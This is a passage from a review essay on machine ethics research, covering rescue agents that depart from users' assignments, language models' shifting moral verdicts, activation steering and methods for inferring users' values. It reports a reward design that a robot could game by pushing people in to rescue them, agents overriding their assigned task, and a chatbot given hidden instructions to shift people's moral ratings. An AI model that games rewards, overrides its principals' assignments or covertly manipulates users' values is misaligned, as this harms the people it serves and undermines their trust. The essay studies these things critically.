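The usual alternative is to give the robot points for good conduct. In a simple version that Dargasz describes, the robot gets 1 point for delivering the package and 1 for rescuing everyone in the water, and loses 1 for pushing someone in. It learns to maximise the total.

Dargasz objects that this assumes numbers attached to outcomes can express everything that matters morally. That commits the designer to consequentialism, the view that only an act's consequences make it right or wrong, and philosophers dispute whether every moral theory can be restated in those terms. Nobody directly decides how to resolve conflicts, either, because whether the robot pushes one person off the bridge to save several others depends on which total is higher. Baum and colleagues add that such a robot cannot justify its choice, since it has only an estimate of future reward.

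The choice of numbers can also have absurd results. If the designer raised the reward for a rescue to 2 points and kept the penalty for pushing at 1, the robot could gain a point each time it pushed someone in and pulled them out.

Reward-based methods can partly address this. Dargasz compares the prototype with a method by Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, which calculates how much weight moral rewards need so that the best strategy never sacrifices them for the delivery. The guarantee applies only where each action has a single predictable result, and it doesn't determine how many points a rescue should earn compared with the penalty for pushing. Someone who thinks the number of lives at stake should affect the verdict may also see the dependence on totals as a strength.

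The prototype uses rewards to train the rescue network. Dargasz considers this acceptable because the robot learns from them how to carry out a duty, not which duty comes first. But the network determines which moves count as a rescue, so its training also affects when the robot detects a conflict between its duties.

### Leaving John to save Sheila

The choice is harder when the agent's task is itself a moral duty than when only a package or points in a game are at stake. *Moral Rebel Agents* (Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo, 2026) studies this in a simulated search and rescue operation. A user sends a rescue vehicle to save a particular victim, and the vehicle may come across others on the way. It can carry two people and can save a victim only before that person's deadline. Some areas are hazardous, and entering them breaks a norm.

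In their example, the user assigns the vehicle to John. Sheila is nearer, but stopping for her would make the vehicle too late for John. Muñoz-Avila and colleagues compare five agents:

- The **amoral** agent takes the direct route to John through the hazards and ignores everyone else.
- The **utilitarian** agent turns aside for Sheila, through hazards if necessary, and John dies.
- The **deontic** agent goes to John by a route that avoids the hazards, and ignores everyone else.
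- The **utilitarian-deontic** agent avoids the hazards but still turns aside for Sheila, so John dies.
- The **dutiful** agent first checks whether it could still save John if it stopped for Sheila. Because it could not, it goes to John by the safe route and afterwards picks up a third victim, Max.

The researchers ran each agent through the same 1,000 random scenarios, each with five victims. In one condition, entering a hazardous square took six units of time instead of one. The amoral agent saved its assigned victim in 72.6% of scenarios and the deontic agent in 81.3%, because shortcuts through hazards used up the time available. Since breaking the norm usually hurt the mission too, the researchers repeated the test without the delay.

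| Agent | Turns aside for others | Avoids hazards | Protects its assignment | Assigned victim saved, no delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amoral | no | no | no | 100% |
| Utilitarian | yes | no | no | 63.3% |
| Deontic | no | yes | no | 81.1% |
| Utilitarian-deontic | yes | yes | no | 50.7% |
| Dutiful | yes | yes | yes | 81.1% |

The dutiful agent also saved more people in total than the utilitarian-deontic agent, an average of 1.54 compared with 1.36. Muñoz-Avila and colleagues conclude that keeping commitments is a separate part of moral agency, which neither utility nor norms provide.

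The comparison is unfair to utilitarianism, however. The agents that count utility use this formula:

U = 100 · rescued + 50 · carrying − 100 · dead − hazard exposure − time

They compare the present with the moment just after they would pick up the extra victim. If Sheila is five safe moves away, collecting her adds 50 and the trip subtracts 5, so the agent goes. John's death would subtract 100, but the agent ignores it if it would happen after the pickup. A utilitarian who thought further ahead would count it. Only the dutiful agent checks what will happen to a second victim, so its better results may come partly from foresight rather than loyalty to the assignment. Separating the two would require testing an agent that looks equally far ahead but treats all the victims alike.

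Obeying the hazard norm also leaves some victims unsaved. Without the delay, the amoral agent saved every assigned victim, so the dutiful agent could have saved the 189 people it lost if it had entered the hazards. The hazards cover a little under a fifth of the map, about the same as the share of assigned victims the dutiful agent lost, which suggests that many of those victims were inside them. Entering the hazards harmed nobody in this version of the simulation. These "rebels" can depart from the user's instructions, but those that follow the norm, like the gatekeeper who turns away the ambulance, have no way to recognise when breaking it is justified.

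The dutiful agent treats its assignment almost as strictly and would not abandon John even to save two other people. A driver who followed the same rule after promising to be home by six would drive past the accident if stopping made him late. The experiment shows how to protect a commitment but doesn't include a test for when something else should override it.

The simulation leaves out most of the good reasons to take an assignment seriously. A dispatcher with several vehicles may have sent one to each victim. If the vehicle sent to John diverts to Sheila, it may find another already there, while nobody is on the way to John. The user may also have information that the vehicle lacks, such as that Sheila is unhurt. Because the simulation has only one vehicle and a user who never reacts, the experiment counts John's death as a harm from disobedience, but not the damage to other people's plans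 or to the user's trust.

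## How do language models judge an act when the context or the user changes?

Muñoz-Avila and colleagues' rescue vehicle follows explicit rules, so anyone can trace why its verdict changed. A language model judges whatever text it receives, and a few extra words can reverse its verdict. Suppose Alice asks whether she may let her phone ring during a meeting. The verdict might change because she mentions a morally relevant fact, such as her father being in hospital, or a value, such as family mattering most to her. It might also change because her earlier messages suggest that she is a nurse, even if her job has nothing to do with the call.

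### Delphi and the ignored phone call

Delphi, which the Allen Institute for AI put online in October 2021, was an early language model built to give moral verdicts. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (*Delphi*, 2021) trained it on 1.7 million moral judgements from five existing datasets. The judgements came from crowd workers and mainly reflect the English-speaking United States of this century. Users could enter an act, ask whether a moral statement was right, or ask Delphi to compare two acts. For a single act, it returned a class (good, discretionary or bad) and a short comment. These are some of its verdicts on phone calls.

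| Act | Class | Comment |
|---|---|---|
| Ignoring a phone call | bad | "It's rude" |
| Ignoring a phone call from your parents | bad | "It's rude" |
| Ignoring a phone call from your parents who abandoned you | discretionary | "It's okay" |
| Ignoring my boss's phone call during my working hours | bad | "It's wrong" |
| The same, if I'm in a meeting | discretionary | "It's okay" |

Jiang and colleagues report that human judges approved 92.1% of Delphi's answers, compared with 52.3% for GPT-3, a general-purpose OpenAI model of the time. GPT-3 reached 83.9% after the researchers worked on its prompts, so Delphi's special training added about eight percentage points to what careful prompting could achieve.

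Delphi's verdicts also changed with some irrelevant details. According to Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*, Delphi judged spending $15 billion on Christmas presents for one's children wasteful but accepted spending $15 million. Nautilus' *AI Is Already Making Moral Choices for Us. Now What?* reports that it judged "becoming a robot" bad but "becoming a cyborg" acceptable. Visitors to Delphi's website soon got racist, sexist and pro-genocidal verdicts, and within days the site carried a disclaimer.

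Jiang and colleagues, quoted in Discover's *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas*, admit that Delphi struggles with unlawful acts, and insist that being in a hurry should never excuse running a red light. Discover points out that an emergency is a harder case, because many people would excuse the driver. To judge whether a violation is justified, a model has to give weight to the emergency and none to the hurry, although both are reasons to arrive sooner.

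Millions of people were already relying on chatbots as decision aids when *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) revisited Delphi. General-purpose models have now largely taken over the role Delphi was built for. An overall score, such as Delphi's 92.1% or the 45% agreement Qwen reached without COMETH, doesn't show how a model's verdict changes when one detail changes.

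### Hostages, screams and family

Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, measured how language models' moral judgments change with context. They took 302 dilemmas in which one of two acts breaks a moral rule, and used GPT-4o to rewrite each in up to three ways. In one dilemma, a gang has kidnapped a group of hostages, and the only way to save them is to kill the gang's leader.

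- The consequentialist version adds that killing him could prevent innocent deaths and further crimes.
- The emotional version adds the hostages' screams and pleas, heard on a recording.
- The relational version replaces the hostages with "your family".

Each model answered every version 60 times, with three wordings of the question and both orders of the options. The effect of a rewrite is

shift = P(break the rule | rewritten version) − P(break the rule | original)

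If a model chose to kill the leader in 12 of 60 answers to the original and in 18 of 60 to the version with screams, the shift would be 0.1, or 10 percentage points.

Of the 22 models, 19 leaned towards keeping the rule in the original dilemmas. Nearly all moved towards breaking it after the rewrites, mostly by 5 to 15 points, and strict models moved about as far as lenient ones. For comparison, 132 people, most of them young Europeans, judged 20 of the dilemmas. The models' averages below are calculated from the paper's figures for each developer. They cover the 108 dilemmas that had all three rewrites.

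| What the rewrite adds | Models' average shift | People's average shift | 95% interval for people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits of breaking the rule | 10 points | 8 points | 4 to 13 |
| Vivid suffering | 6 points | 11 points | 4 to 18 |
| A close relationship | 5 points | 12 points | 5 to 19 |

Sauter and Schirmer conclude that models respond most to explicit benefits and people most to relationships and emotion. The order of these effects is fairly clear for the models but not for people, because the intervals for people overlap almost completely. Survey participants were also told to follow their first intuition, which may have reduced the effect of benefits that take some thought to weigh.

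They also find that a model can agree with people about the original dilemmas without changing its verdicts as people do. GPT-4o-mini agreed with people on 13 of the 20 originals, and OpenHermes 2.5, a small open model, on only 7. Yet OpenHermes's verdicts shifted more like people's for two of the three kinds of rewrite. With only 20 dilemmas, a correlation below about 0.45 could easily arise by chance, and only 6 of the study's 66 correlations are higher than that, so it is hard to say that any of these models changes its verdicts as people do.

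A larger shift in a model's judgment is not necessarily better. The prospect of further crimes is a new reason to kill the leader, so a model that ignored it would miss something relevant. The screams add less, since anyone would expect hostages to be terrified. Moral theories disagree about whether it matters that the hostages are your family.

Sauter and Schirmer acknowledge that they didn't test morally irrelevant changes, such as the colour of the leader's jacket. If such a change moved the verdict by five points too, much of the apparent sensitivity to context would only be instability. All the rewrites were also meant to favour breaking the rule, so it would help to test some that strengthen the case for keeping it. If the leader were a frightened sixteen-year-old, for example, a model that responds to reasons should become less likely to endorse killing him.

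When a scenario contained an explicit command, such as a military order to stand down while civilians were in danger, the rewrites changed people's judgments a great deal but most models' judgments very little. Sauter and Schirmer suspect that training models to follow instructions also makes them defer to orders within a scenario. This is a guess from a few cases, but it matters for any agent that must recognise when to disobey.

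The main tests ran with the models' reasoning modes off. Turning reasoning on changed GPT-5.1's shifts by at most 1.4 points. For Qwen3 8B, a much smaller model, the shifts fell from 17.5 to 11.6 points for consequentialist rewrites and changed little for the others. Two models are too few to establish how reasoning affects context sensitivity in general.

### Turning sensitivity up or down

Sauter and Schirmer want designers to be able to choose how sensitive a model is. They suggest that a legal system might need to follow rules strictly, while a personal assistant might need to respond to emotions or relationships. They tried to provide this control in Llama 3.1 8B through activation steering, which changes the numbers a model computes internally as it processes a prompt.

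They first recorded the model's internal activations for each original dilemma and its rewrite, and subtracted one set from the other. They averaged the differences into a vector, s, for each kind of rewrite, giving more weight to dilemmas where the rewrite had made the model more willing to break the rule. When the model judged a new dilemma, they added a multiple of this vector to its activations, h:

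h′ = h + α · s

They then rescaled the result to its original length. A positive α is meant to increase the model's sensitivity and a negative one to reduce it. In 32 new dilemmas, raising α by 1 increased the probability of breaking the rule by 1.7 to 2.6 points, depending on the kind of rewrite. The intervention also lowered scores on tests of general ability and ethics by 1 to 3 points.

However, the vector may not control sensitivity to context. When Sauter and Schirmer applied it to the original dilemmas, which contained no screams or relatives, it raised rule-breaking by 2.0 to 2.8 points per unit, about as much as before. They treat this as simulating the missing context. A simpler reading is that the vector changes the model's willingness to break rules whatever the prompt contains. If so, applying it to every prompt would shift both the original and the rewritten verdicts and leave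 the gap between them much the same.

### When the user seems to be a judge

Fourie, Ray and Manicom (2026), in *User identity conditions moral wrongness ratings in non-reasoning large language models*, kept the act fixed and changed who seemed to be asking. They wrote conversations for users in 20 professions, including judge, physician, debt collector and casino pit boss. In the first four messages, the user named the job once and then discussed ordinary problems at work. These messages were similar in length for every profession, expressed no moral opinion and mentioned none of the acts being tested.

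The user then asked for a quick rating of one act, from 0 (not wrong at all) to 100 (deeply wrong). The ten acts correspond to the philosopher Bernard Gert's rules of common morality:

- Five rules forbid harming people directly: do not kill, cause pain, disable, deprive of freedom or deprive of pleasure.
- Five protect trust and cooperation: do not deceive, break promises, cheat, break the law or neglect your duty.

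Gert held that these rules bind all rational people, whatever their status or culture. A model that applied them this way would give the judge and the debt collector the same rating.

Fourie and colleagues held 12,000 conversations, half with GPT-4.1-mini and half with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. GPT-4.1-mini's average rating differed between the most lenient and harshest professions by 36 points for breaking the law and by 37 for depriving someone of pleasure. Gemini's widest gap was 22 points, for breaking the law. For several professions, including the judge and the debt collector, GPT-4.1-mini rated breaking the law worse than killing.

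The ratings often changed in ways that fitted the user's job. GPT-4.1-mini rated cheating highest when the user was a pit boss, whose work involves catching cheats, and Gemini gave its second highest rating for cheating with the same user. Ratings for breaking the law were relatively lenient when the user was a community organiser. But the two models didn't always agree. When the user was a judge, GPT-4.1-mini rated breaking the law near the top of the scale, while Gemini's ratings were much lower and varied more.

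The table shows the share of variation in each model's ratings that the user's profession accounts for. The rest is variation between repeated conversations in which the user has the same profession.

| Act | GPT-4.1-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|
| Deceiving | 73% | 61% |
| Breaking the law | 62% | 31% |
| Depriving of pleasure | 54% | 34% |
| Breaking a promise | 43% | 46% |
| Killing | 37% | 11% |

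These percentages are shares of the variation in ratings, so they don't measure how much the ratings changed. Gemini's ratings for killing averaged 99.5 and hardly varied, so 11% of their variation is a tiny amount.

The study shows that ratings depend on the earlier conversation, but not exactly which part matters. Each profession seems to have had one script, which the researchers repeated 30 times for each act. The repeats make it unlikely that the differences are random, but they can't separate the effect of the user being a judge from the effect of that particular conversation. Several scripts per profession would help. The study also lacks a neutral baseline, because in pilot tests the models assigned the user a profession even when the conversation was generic. So it can't show whether the models' ratings were unusually harsh for the judge or unusually lenient for the organiser.

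A more charitable explanation is that the model uses the user's job to guess what a vague phrase means. "Breaking the law" could mean jaywalking or armed robbery. A debt collector who breaks the law might be threatening people, while a community organiser might be holding a march without a permit. If the model is filling in missing facts this way, its ratings for different users should converge once the prompt describes the act in detail. Fourie and colleagues described each act in a single phrase, so their results don't show whether this happens.

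The study also does not show whether reasoning reduces the effect, because neither model used it. Reasoning could lead a model to identify the user's job as irrelevant, but it could also lead the model to construct an argument that suits the job.

### Values in the prompt

Designers can also tell a model which moral considerations to use. *Structured Moral Reasoning in Language Models* (Chakraborty, Wang and Jurgens, 2025) tested whether this helps, using 12 open models and four datasets of moral questions. It compared three kinds of prompt with one that asked only for a verdict.

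| Prompt | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Give reasons, then a verdict | 3.6 points |
| Reason with Schwartz's ten values and care ethics | 3.7 points |
| Reason from first principles | 7.3 points |

Care ethics bases moral judgments on empathy and on duties within relationships. The first-principles prompt instructs the model to identify the basic truths of a case and reason from them to a conclusion.

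Chakraborty and colleagues conclude that explicit moral structure improves models' judgements. Their figures support this for first principles, but the values and care ethics added only 0.1 points to the gain from having the model give any reasons at all. That pairing was the best of 32 combinations of value systems and ethical theories that the researchers had tried on two of the models and the same datasets. Average accuracy across the combinations ranged only from 59% to 63%, so choosing different values would have made little difference. The researchers write in their introduction that small and medium-sized models benefit most, but in their analysis that larger ones do.

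In one of its examples, the scenario is rejecting a job offer at the last minute, the value is the right to work, and the correct answer is "support". When Llama 3.1 8B gave reasons without any further structure, it answered "oppose" on the grounds that a late rejection lets the employer down. With the first-principles prompt, it concluded that a right to work concerns the freedom to choose a job, not the timing, and answered "support". That seems a better reading of the value. But someone can have a right to turn down a job and still treat the employer badly, so an accurate answer here doesn't establish whether the rejection is permissible all things considered.

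In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) compared the values that ten models profess with the values their chosen actions express. To measure professed values, they used a standard questionnaire in which respondents rate how well each of 40 short portraits fits them. To measure the values expressed by the models' choices, they turned 3,000 requests for advice on Reddit into 15,000 questions, each offering four actions that express different values. In one request, a separated father plans to take his three-year-old son to his new partner's house without consulting the mother. She could insist on being consulted, propose a meeting to revisit their agreement, focus on the child's enjoyment, or appeal to family traditions.

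The correlation between professed values and chosen actions was 0.32 for the models and 0.41 for a group of 47 Americans. A perfect match would be 1. Huang and colleagues call this mismatch a gap between knowledge and action. Since each comparison covers only ten values, correlations this low are hard to distinguish from no relationship.

GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 wrote the possible actions, and some values may produce better advice than others, so the gap need not be a failure to live up to one's values. A mother who cares about tradition may still see that a meeting is more likely to work. Differences in the quality of advice would help explain why the ten models made almost identical choices, with correlations of 0.99 or more, and why these matched people's average choices just as closely. They can't be the whole explanation, because individual people differed widely from one another. The models'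 uniformity is also a problem for personal agents because, without further information, a model would give much the same advice to users who want very different things.

In a second test, the researchers gave four of the models a value for each question. When asked for the action that best reflected the value, the models chose correctly 88.7% of the time. When asked to answer as a person who strongly held the value, they were less accurate. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell the most, by 3.9 points on average and by 6.6 points when the value was achievement. Huang and colleagues interpret the drop as resistance to role-play. But people who strongly value achievement don't put it first in every decision, so some of the answers marked wrong may be reasonable.

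### Which models the results describe

Fourie and colleagues analysed only GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, after abandoning Claude Haiku 4.5 because of its cost. The other three studies tested these models:

| Developer | Rewritten dilemmas | Structured prompts | Professed and chosen values |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-4.1, GPT-5.1 | | GPT-4o |
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Haiku, Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 | | Claude Sonnet 4 |
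| Google | | | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Meta | Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B and 70B | Llama 2 13B, 3.1 8B, 3.2 3B, 3.3 70B | Llama 4 Maverick |
| Mistral, and others using its models | Mistral 7B, Mixtral 8x7B, Zephyr 7B, OpenHermes 2.5 | Mistral 7B, Nemo, Large | |
| Alibaba | Qwen1.5 7B, Qwen2 7B, Qwen3 4B and 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B and 14B | Qwen 2.5 72B |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek LLM 7B, V3, V3.1 | | DeepSeek V3 |
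| Others | | Phi-4, Olmo 7B and 32B | Grok 4, Kimi K2, Seed 1.6, GLM-4.5 |

By October 2026 most of these were no longer their developers' leading models. OpenAI had moved on to GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic to Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, Google to Gemini 4 Argon, Meta to Muse Spark and xAI to Grok 4.6, and DeepSeek, Kimi and GLM had newer versions. The exact figures can't be carried over to current systems, because Sauter and Schirmer found that newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic shifted less than older ones, while newer Llama and DeepSeek models shifted more.

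### Separating facts, values and identity

Sauter and Schirmer's dilemmas include no information about the user, so the changes to the text must explain the shifts. There were no morally irrelevant changes for comparison, however, so it is unclear how much the models responded to moral content. Fourie and colleagues' users state no values and ask about the same acts in the same words, so the ratings must depend on something else in the conversation, possibly the user's identity or the facts that the model infers from it.

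Huang and colleagues' second test comes closest to isolating the effect of a value, because the situation and the four actions stay the same while the assigned value changes. But the researchers tell the model to apply the value or play someone who holds it. No user says "family matters most to me" and then asks whether an act is permissible. Chakraborty and colleagues don't test this either, since they give the model the same framework for every user and measure accuracy.

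A better experiment would vary all these things together. Alice's question could describe the meeting and the call in full, and then differ in four details:

- whether the call is urgent
- whether she says that family comes first for her
- whether her earlier messages suggest that she is a nurse or an accountant
- whether her phone is black or white

Using every combination gives 16 prompts. The verdict should depend on the urgency of the call but not on the colour of the phone. If the model still gave the nurse and the accountant different verdicts when the prompt said the call was unrelated to work, it would be responding to who Alice seemed to be. If the verdicts differed only when the prompt left out what the call was about, the model would probably be guessing at the missing facts, and could ask her instead.

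The effect of Alice's stated value is harder to assess. Caring about her family may be a good reason to let her phone ring when the disturbance is small, but it doesn't reduce her colleagues' need for quiet. Bob might ask the same model whether Alice's phone may ring and get the opposite verdict. If the verdicts differ because Alice mentioned her father's illness, she can tell Bob about it and he can reconsider. But they learn nothing about whether her phone may ring if the verdicts differ because the model assumed that she was a nurse and he was a judge.

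## When is it better to ask users than to infer their values?

A model that can't determine whether Alice's call is from a hospital or a salesman can ask her, and it can also ask what she values. But asking and inferring differ only in degree, because most systems that infer something about people start from what people told them. Kim and colleagues' model infers weights from Moral Machine visitors' answers about imaginary crashes, and Elessar's simulated agents act on preferences that students gave in a survey. Even a direct answer needs some interpretation, since Alice's "yes, ring" could apply to this call or to every call from her father.

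A program can ask users about their general values, about sample cases, or about the act it is judging. Each kind of question is closer to the decision than the one before.

| What the phone asks Alice | What it still has to infer | When she can answer |
|---|---|---|
| "How important is family to you?" | How much family counts against quiet, and in which situations | Once, at any time |
| "If your sister called during a meeting to chat, should I ring?" | Whether today's call is like that one | In advance, for several cases |
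| "Your father is calling. Should I ring?" | Very little about her wishes | Only while he is calling |

Asking a user whether her phone may ring during a particular meeting leaves the least to infer, but she has to answer every time, and the buzz that alerts her to the question disturbs the meeting. Her answer to a question about her general values can stay useful for years, but the phone has to infer much more from it to decide whether to ring.

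### Working back from a driver's route

*Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), describes a method that uses a person's behaviour to infer how much weight they give each value, but only after asking other people what each value means in practice.

In the first step, experts compare pairs of options, such as two car journeys, and state how much better one serves a particular value. The method expresses each comparison as a number between 0 and 1:

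y = e^A(τ) / (e^A(τ) + e^A(τ′))

Here A(τ) is how well journey τ serves the value, and y is 0.5 if the two journeys serve it equally well. If experts can't give a precise y, they can rate each journey instead. Ratings of 4 and 2 for sustainability, for example, give y ≈ 0.88. A neural network is then trained to produce scores that reproduce all the comparisons. The comparisons determine only the differences between scores, which is enough because adding the same amount to every journey's score changes no preferences. But using ratings this way assumes that the step from 1 to 2 means as much as the step from 4 to 5. An expert who avoids the ends of the scale will seem to see smaller differences than one who uses all of it.

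In the second step, the program observes which journeys a particular person chooses. It guesses her weights, calculates how a driver with those weights would behave, and compares how often she and that hypothetical driver take each road. It then adjusts the weights to reduce the difference. This method, called inverse reinforcement learning, infers the rewards that would explain a person's behaviour.

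Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues illustrate the idea with a driver who weights efficiency twice as heavily as sustainability. The scores are negative because they represent the time and fuel used.

| Route | Efficiency | Sustainability | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| City centre | −1.8 | −2.0 | 2 × (−1.8) − 2.0 = −5.6 |
| Motorway | −2.1 | −1.2 | 2 × (−2.1) − 1.2 = −5.4 |

A driver takes the motorway, although it is slower and she cares more about efficiency than sustainability. Someone who saw only this choice might conclude that she cares more about sustainability. The motorway is 0.3 worse on efficiency and 0.8 better on sustainability, so the choice fits any driver who gives efficiency less than about 2.7 times the weight of sustainability. The program needs data on her choices between other routes to narrow this range.

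The researchers tested the method on simulated agents in two settings. In one, firefighters balanced professional practice against saving as many lives as possible. The program recovered their weights to within about 0.002 and predicted over 99% of their preferences between random pairs of action sequences. In the other, drivers crossed part of Shanghai's road network, which the researchers divided into 714 road segments. The program reproduced the drivers' routes perfectly but did not always find the right weights, as in this case:

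| | Sustainability | Comfort | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver's actual weights | 0 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Weights the program learned | 0.148 | 0.405 | 0.447 |

Cars use less fuel on faster roads, so sustainability and efficiency usually favour the same route, and different weights can explain the same behaviour. The error in the learned weights matters only when the two values conflict. Suppose a new route scores 4 points better on sustainability and 1 point worse on efficiency, with no difference in comfort. The driver doesn't care about sustainability, so she would reject it. The learned weights give 4 × 0.148 − 0.447 ≈ 0.15 in its favour, so the program would recommend it. Asking whether she takes fast roads to save time or fuel would probably reveal the mistake, but watching her drive the old roads for longer would not.

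The simulated drivers' values were also much easier to infer than real drivers' would be. They chose routes by their values and considered other needs only to break ties, whereas a real driver may take the motorway because her child gets carsick in traffic. The researchers gave the program each simulated driver's complete strategy instead of a sample of journeys, so the tests don't show how much behaviour it would have to observe. The method also assumes that everyone agrees on what each value means.

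The most serious limitation for judging exceptions is that each person has one fixed set of weights. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues mention a driver who usually prefers efficiency but switches to sustainability in densely populated areas. They leave such cases for later work. A phone with fixed weights would have to average Alice's behaviour at work with her behaviour while her mother was ill.

### Eight questions out of 131

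A program can also start from a short survey and infer the rest. In *VISTA*, Xu, Adams and colleagues (2026) present a system that does this in three parts:

1. One network turns a person's answers into a profile of 32 numbers, with an estimate of how uncertain each is.
2. A second network turns the profile into a vector that changes the internal activations of Llama 3 8B. Sauter and Schirmer steered a similar model with one vector for each kind of context, whereas VISTA produces a vector for each person.
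3. A selection rule chooses the next question by how much its answer should reveal about the person's other answers. It stops when the best remaining question promises less than a set fraction of what the first one did.

The main test used the World Values Survey, an international survey of attitudes to subjects such as religion, politics and ethics. From 5,652 respondents in the United States and Britain, the researchers used 3,956 to train the system and 848 to test it. They rewrote each question as a choice between a statement, such as "religion is important in my life", and its opposite. This makes the answers easy to compare, but it treats mildly religious and devout people the same.

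Xu and colleagues report that VISTA stopped after an average of 8.1 of its 131 possible questions and kept 94% of the accuracy improvement gained from using all of a person's answers. The first question alone provided 44% of the improvement, and the first two provided 70%. A standard adaptive test, which places each person on a single scale, stopped after 6.7 questions and kept 31% of the improvement, or 42% with the best stopping threshold.

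However, the improvement is small. The table shows how often the steered model predicted a person's unseen answers when it could use all of their other answers. Contested questions are those that divide the population more evenly.

| What the model had to go on | All questions | Contested questions |
|---|---|---|
| The person's own profile | 64.9% | 55.5% |
| An average profile | 63.3% | 51.9% |
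| Another person's profile | 62.6% | 51.9% |
| The person's answers, written in the prompt | 62.3% | 55.2% |

Predictions based on the individual user were 1.6 percentage points more accurate than predictions based on the average profile, and 3.6 points more accurate on contested questions. A program that ignored the user and always chose the most common answer among people in the training data would have done better overall, with an accuracy of about 73%.

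The profile contains more information than these results suggest. VISTA's first network, which runs before the language model, predicts 78.9% of the answers with the profile and 72.7% without any information about the person. Most of the loss therefore occurs when the system uses the profile to steer the language model, and asking users more questions would not fix that.

A model that sides with the majority is wrong every time a user disagrees with most people. Xu and colleagues studied this problem in another survey, of 858 Americans. VISTA predicted people's opinions on medicine, science and risk from 18 answers about their general beliefs, such as whether the world is a safe place. Steering raised accuracy by 11.2 points when a person held a minority opinion and lowered it by 3.7 points when the person agreed with most others. Even with steering, VISTA predicted only 24% of minority opinions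 correctly. Users with unusual views therefore have the most to gain from inference, but they still have good reason to want to be asked.

The model also wrote opinions in its own words. When the prompt included the person's general beliefs, the model repeated them in 78% of its texts, whatever the topic. With VISTA, it did so in under 1%. In one example, a respondent thought that providing retirement income was not the federal government's job. Given a written profile, the model argued for a larger government role, but with VISTA it argued for the respondent's view. Such successes were uncommon. Among minority opinions, using the person's own profile changed the text to agree with them in 8.1% of cases and to disagree with them in 5.7%.

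All these tests measure agreement with survey answers. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that survey answers are not behaviour, and they leave tests on concrete moral dilemmas to future work. Eight answers about religion and politics may do little to help a model judge whether Alice's phone should ring.

### Checking the reasons for an answer

A program has less to infer if it also knows why a person gave an answer. *On Representing Humans' Soft-Ethics Preferences As Dispositions* (Donati, Assadi and colleagues, 2024) uses a questionnaire with thirteen everyday scenarios. In one, you are about to leave a post office when the ticket machine breaks and a clerk starts writing out queue numbers by hand, and you decide whether to stop and help. In another, you decide whether to enter a private park through an open gate and steal ripe fruit from its trees when nobody is around.

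After answering yes or no, people rate from 1 to 5 how much each of four considerations influenced them: consequences for others, consequences for themselves, personal experience, and respect for the law. Donati and colleagues propose a check, SOUNDJ ("sound justification"), that tests whether the ratings fit the answer.

| Scenario | Answer | Rating | Does the reason fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post office | help | consequences for others: 4 | yes |
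| Post office | help | consequences for others: 1 | no |
| Post office | don't help | consequences for others: 1 | yes |
| Post office | don't help | consequences for others: 4 | no |
| Fruit | steal | respect for the law: low | yes |
| Fruit | steal | respect for the law: high | no |

Only answers that pass the check would become rules in the user's profile. Each rule would apply to every scenario that tests the same considerations. The researchers have not built the check but assume a function that returns the right result. They note that this function would have to account for context, since "yes" is, for instance, the generous answer at the post office but the dishonest one in the park.

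As described, the check could discard some of the most informative answers. A former clerk might help because she remembers what such days are like, and rate personal experience at 5 and consequences for others at 1. Someone else might take fruit for a child who is faint with hunger, after thinking hard about the law. Users rate how much a consideration weighed in their choice, and it can weigh heavily without deciding it. The check would also fail an ambulance driver who takes the park rule seriously but drives in anyway, treating a justified violation as a confused answer. A follow-up question could reveal what outweighed the rule.

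The profile could also generalise too far. If a person takes the fruit and says that the law hardly mattered, Donati and colleagues would infer that the person is disposed to defy the law. If the program applied that inference to every scenario about the law, it would treat stealing an apple as evidence that the person would commit tax fraud.

De Ninno, Inverardi and Belotti (2025), in *Beyond Value Elicitation*, doubt that fixed categories of values can describe a person. They argue that values are often tacit, and that people may form their moral views in response to a situation instead of consulting an existing ranking of values. Their study therefore has participants play themselves in a role-playing game. A game master describes the setting, plays the other characters and decides the consequences of each choice. The researchers record what the players decide, how they justify it, and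 what influenced them inside and outside the game.

GPT-4o then turns these records into a written moral profile of each player that doesn't list or rank values. The researchers test the profiles by having the model predict each player's answers to a later questionnaire about new dilemmas in the same field. They compare several versions of the model and report better predictions when the instructions led the model to connect a player's actions with their motives and their knowledge of the field.

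The game combines asking with observation, since players both act and explain themselves. This could help designers understand a few future users in depth before building a system, as De Ninno and colleagues intend, but it would take too much time and effort for setting up a phone. The new dilemmas come from the same field as the game, so good predictions would not show that a profile applies to other parts of life. And if people form their moral views as they play, the game master's choices may help shape the values that the profile records.

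### Answers that change

Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) found in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* that a brief conversation can change a person's moral judgements. They analysed data from 53 people recruited at the University of Hong Kong, with an average age of about 23. Participants rated eight wrongs, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly, from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral).

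After each rating, participants talked to a chatbot for five minutes. In four cases, the chatbot discussed the wrong they had just rated, with hidden instructions to try to lower any rating above 5 and raise any below it. In the other four, it chatted about something neutral, such as whether they preferred cats or dogs. Participants rated each wrong again right after the conversation, and 47 of them rated the wrongs again about two weeks later.

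| Conversation | Before | Straight after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for leniency (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Neutral topic (the same 47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |
| Chatbot argued for strictness (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |

The chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, but extreme ratings tend to drift that way anyway when people repeat a test. To allow for this, Teng and colleagues compared these ratings with others that had also started high or low but came from neutral conversations. Straight after the conversations, only the ratings the chatbot had tried to change had moved, which is good evidence of an immediate effect.

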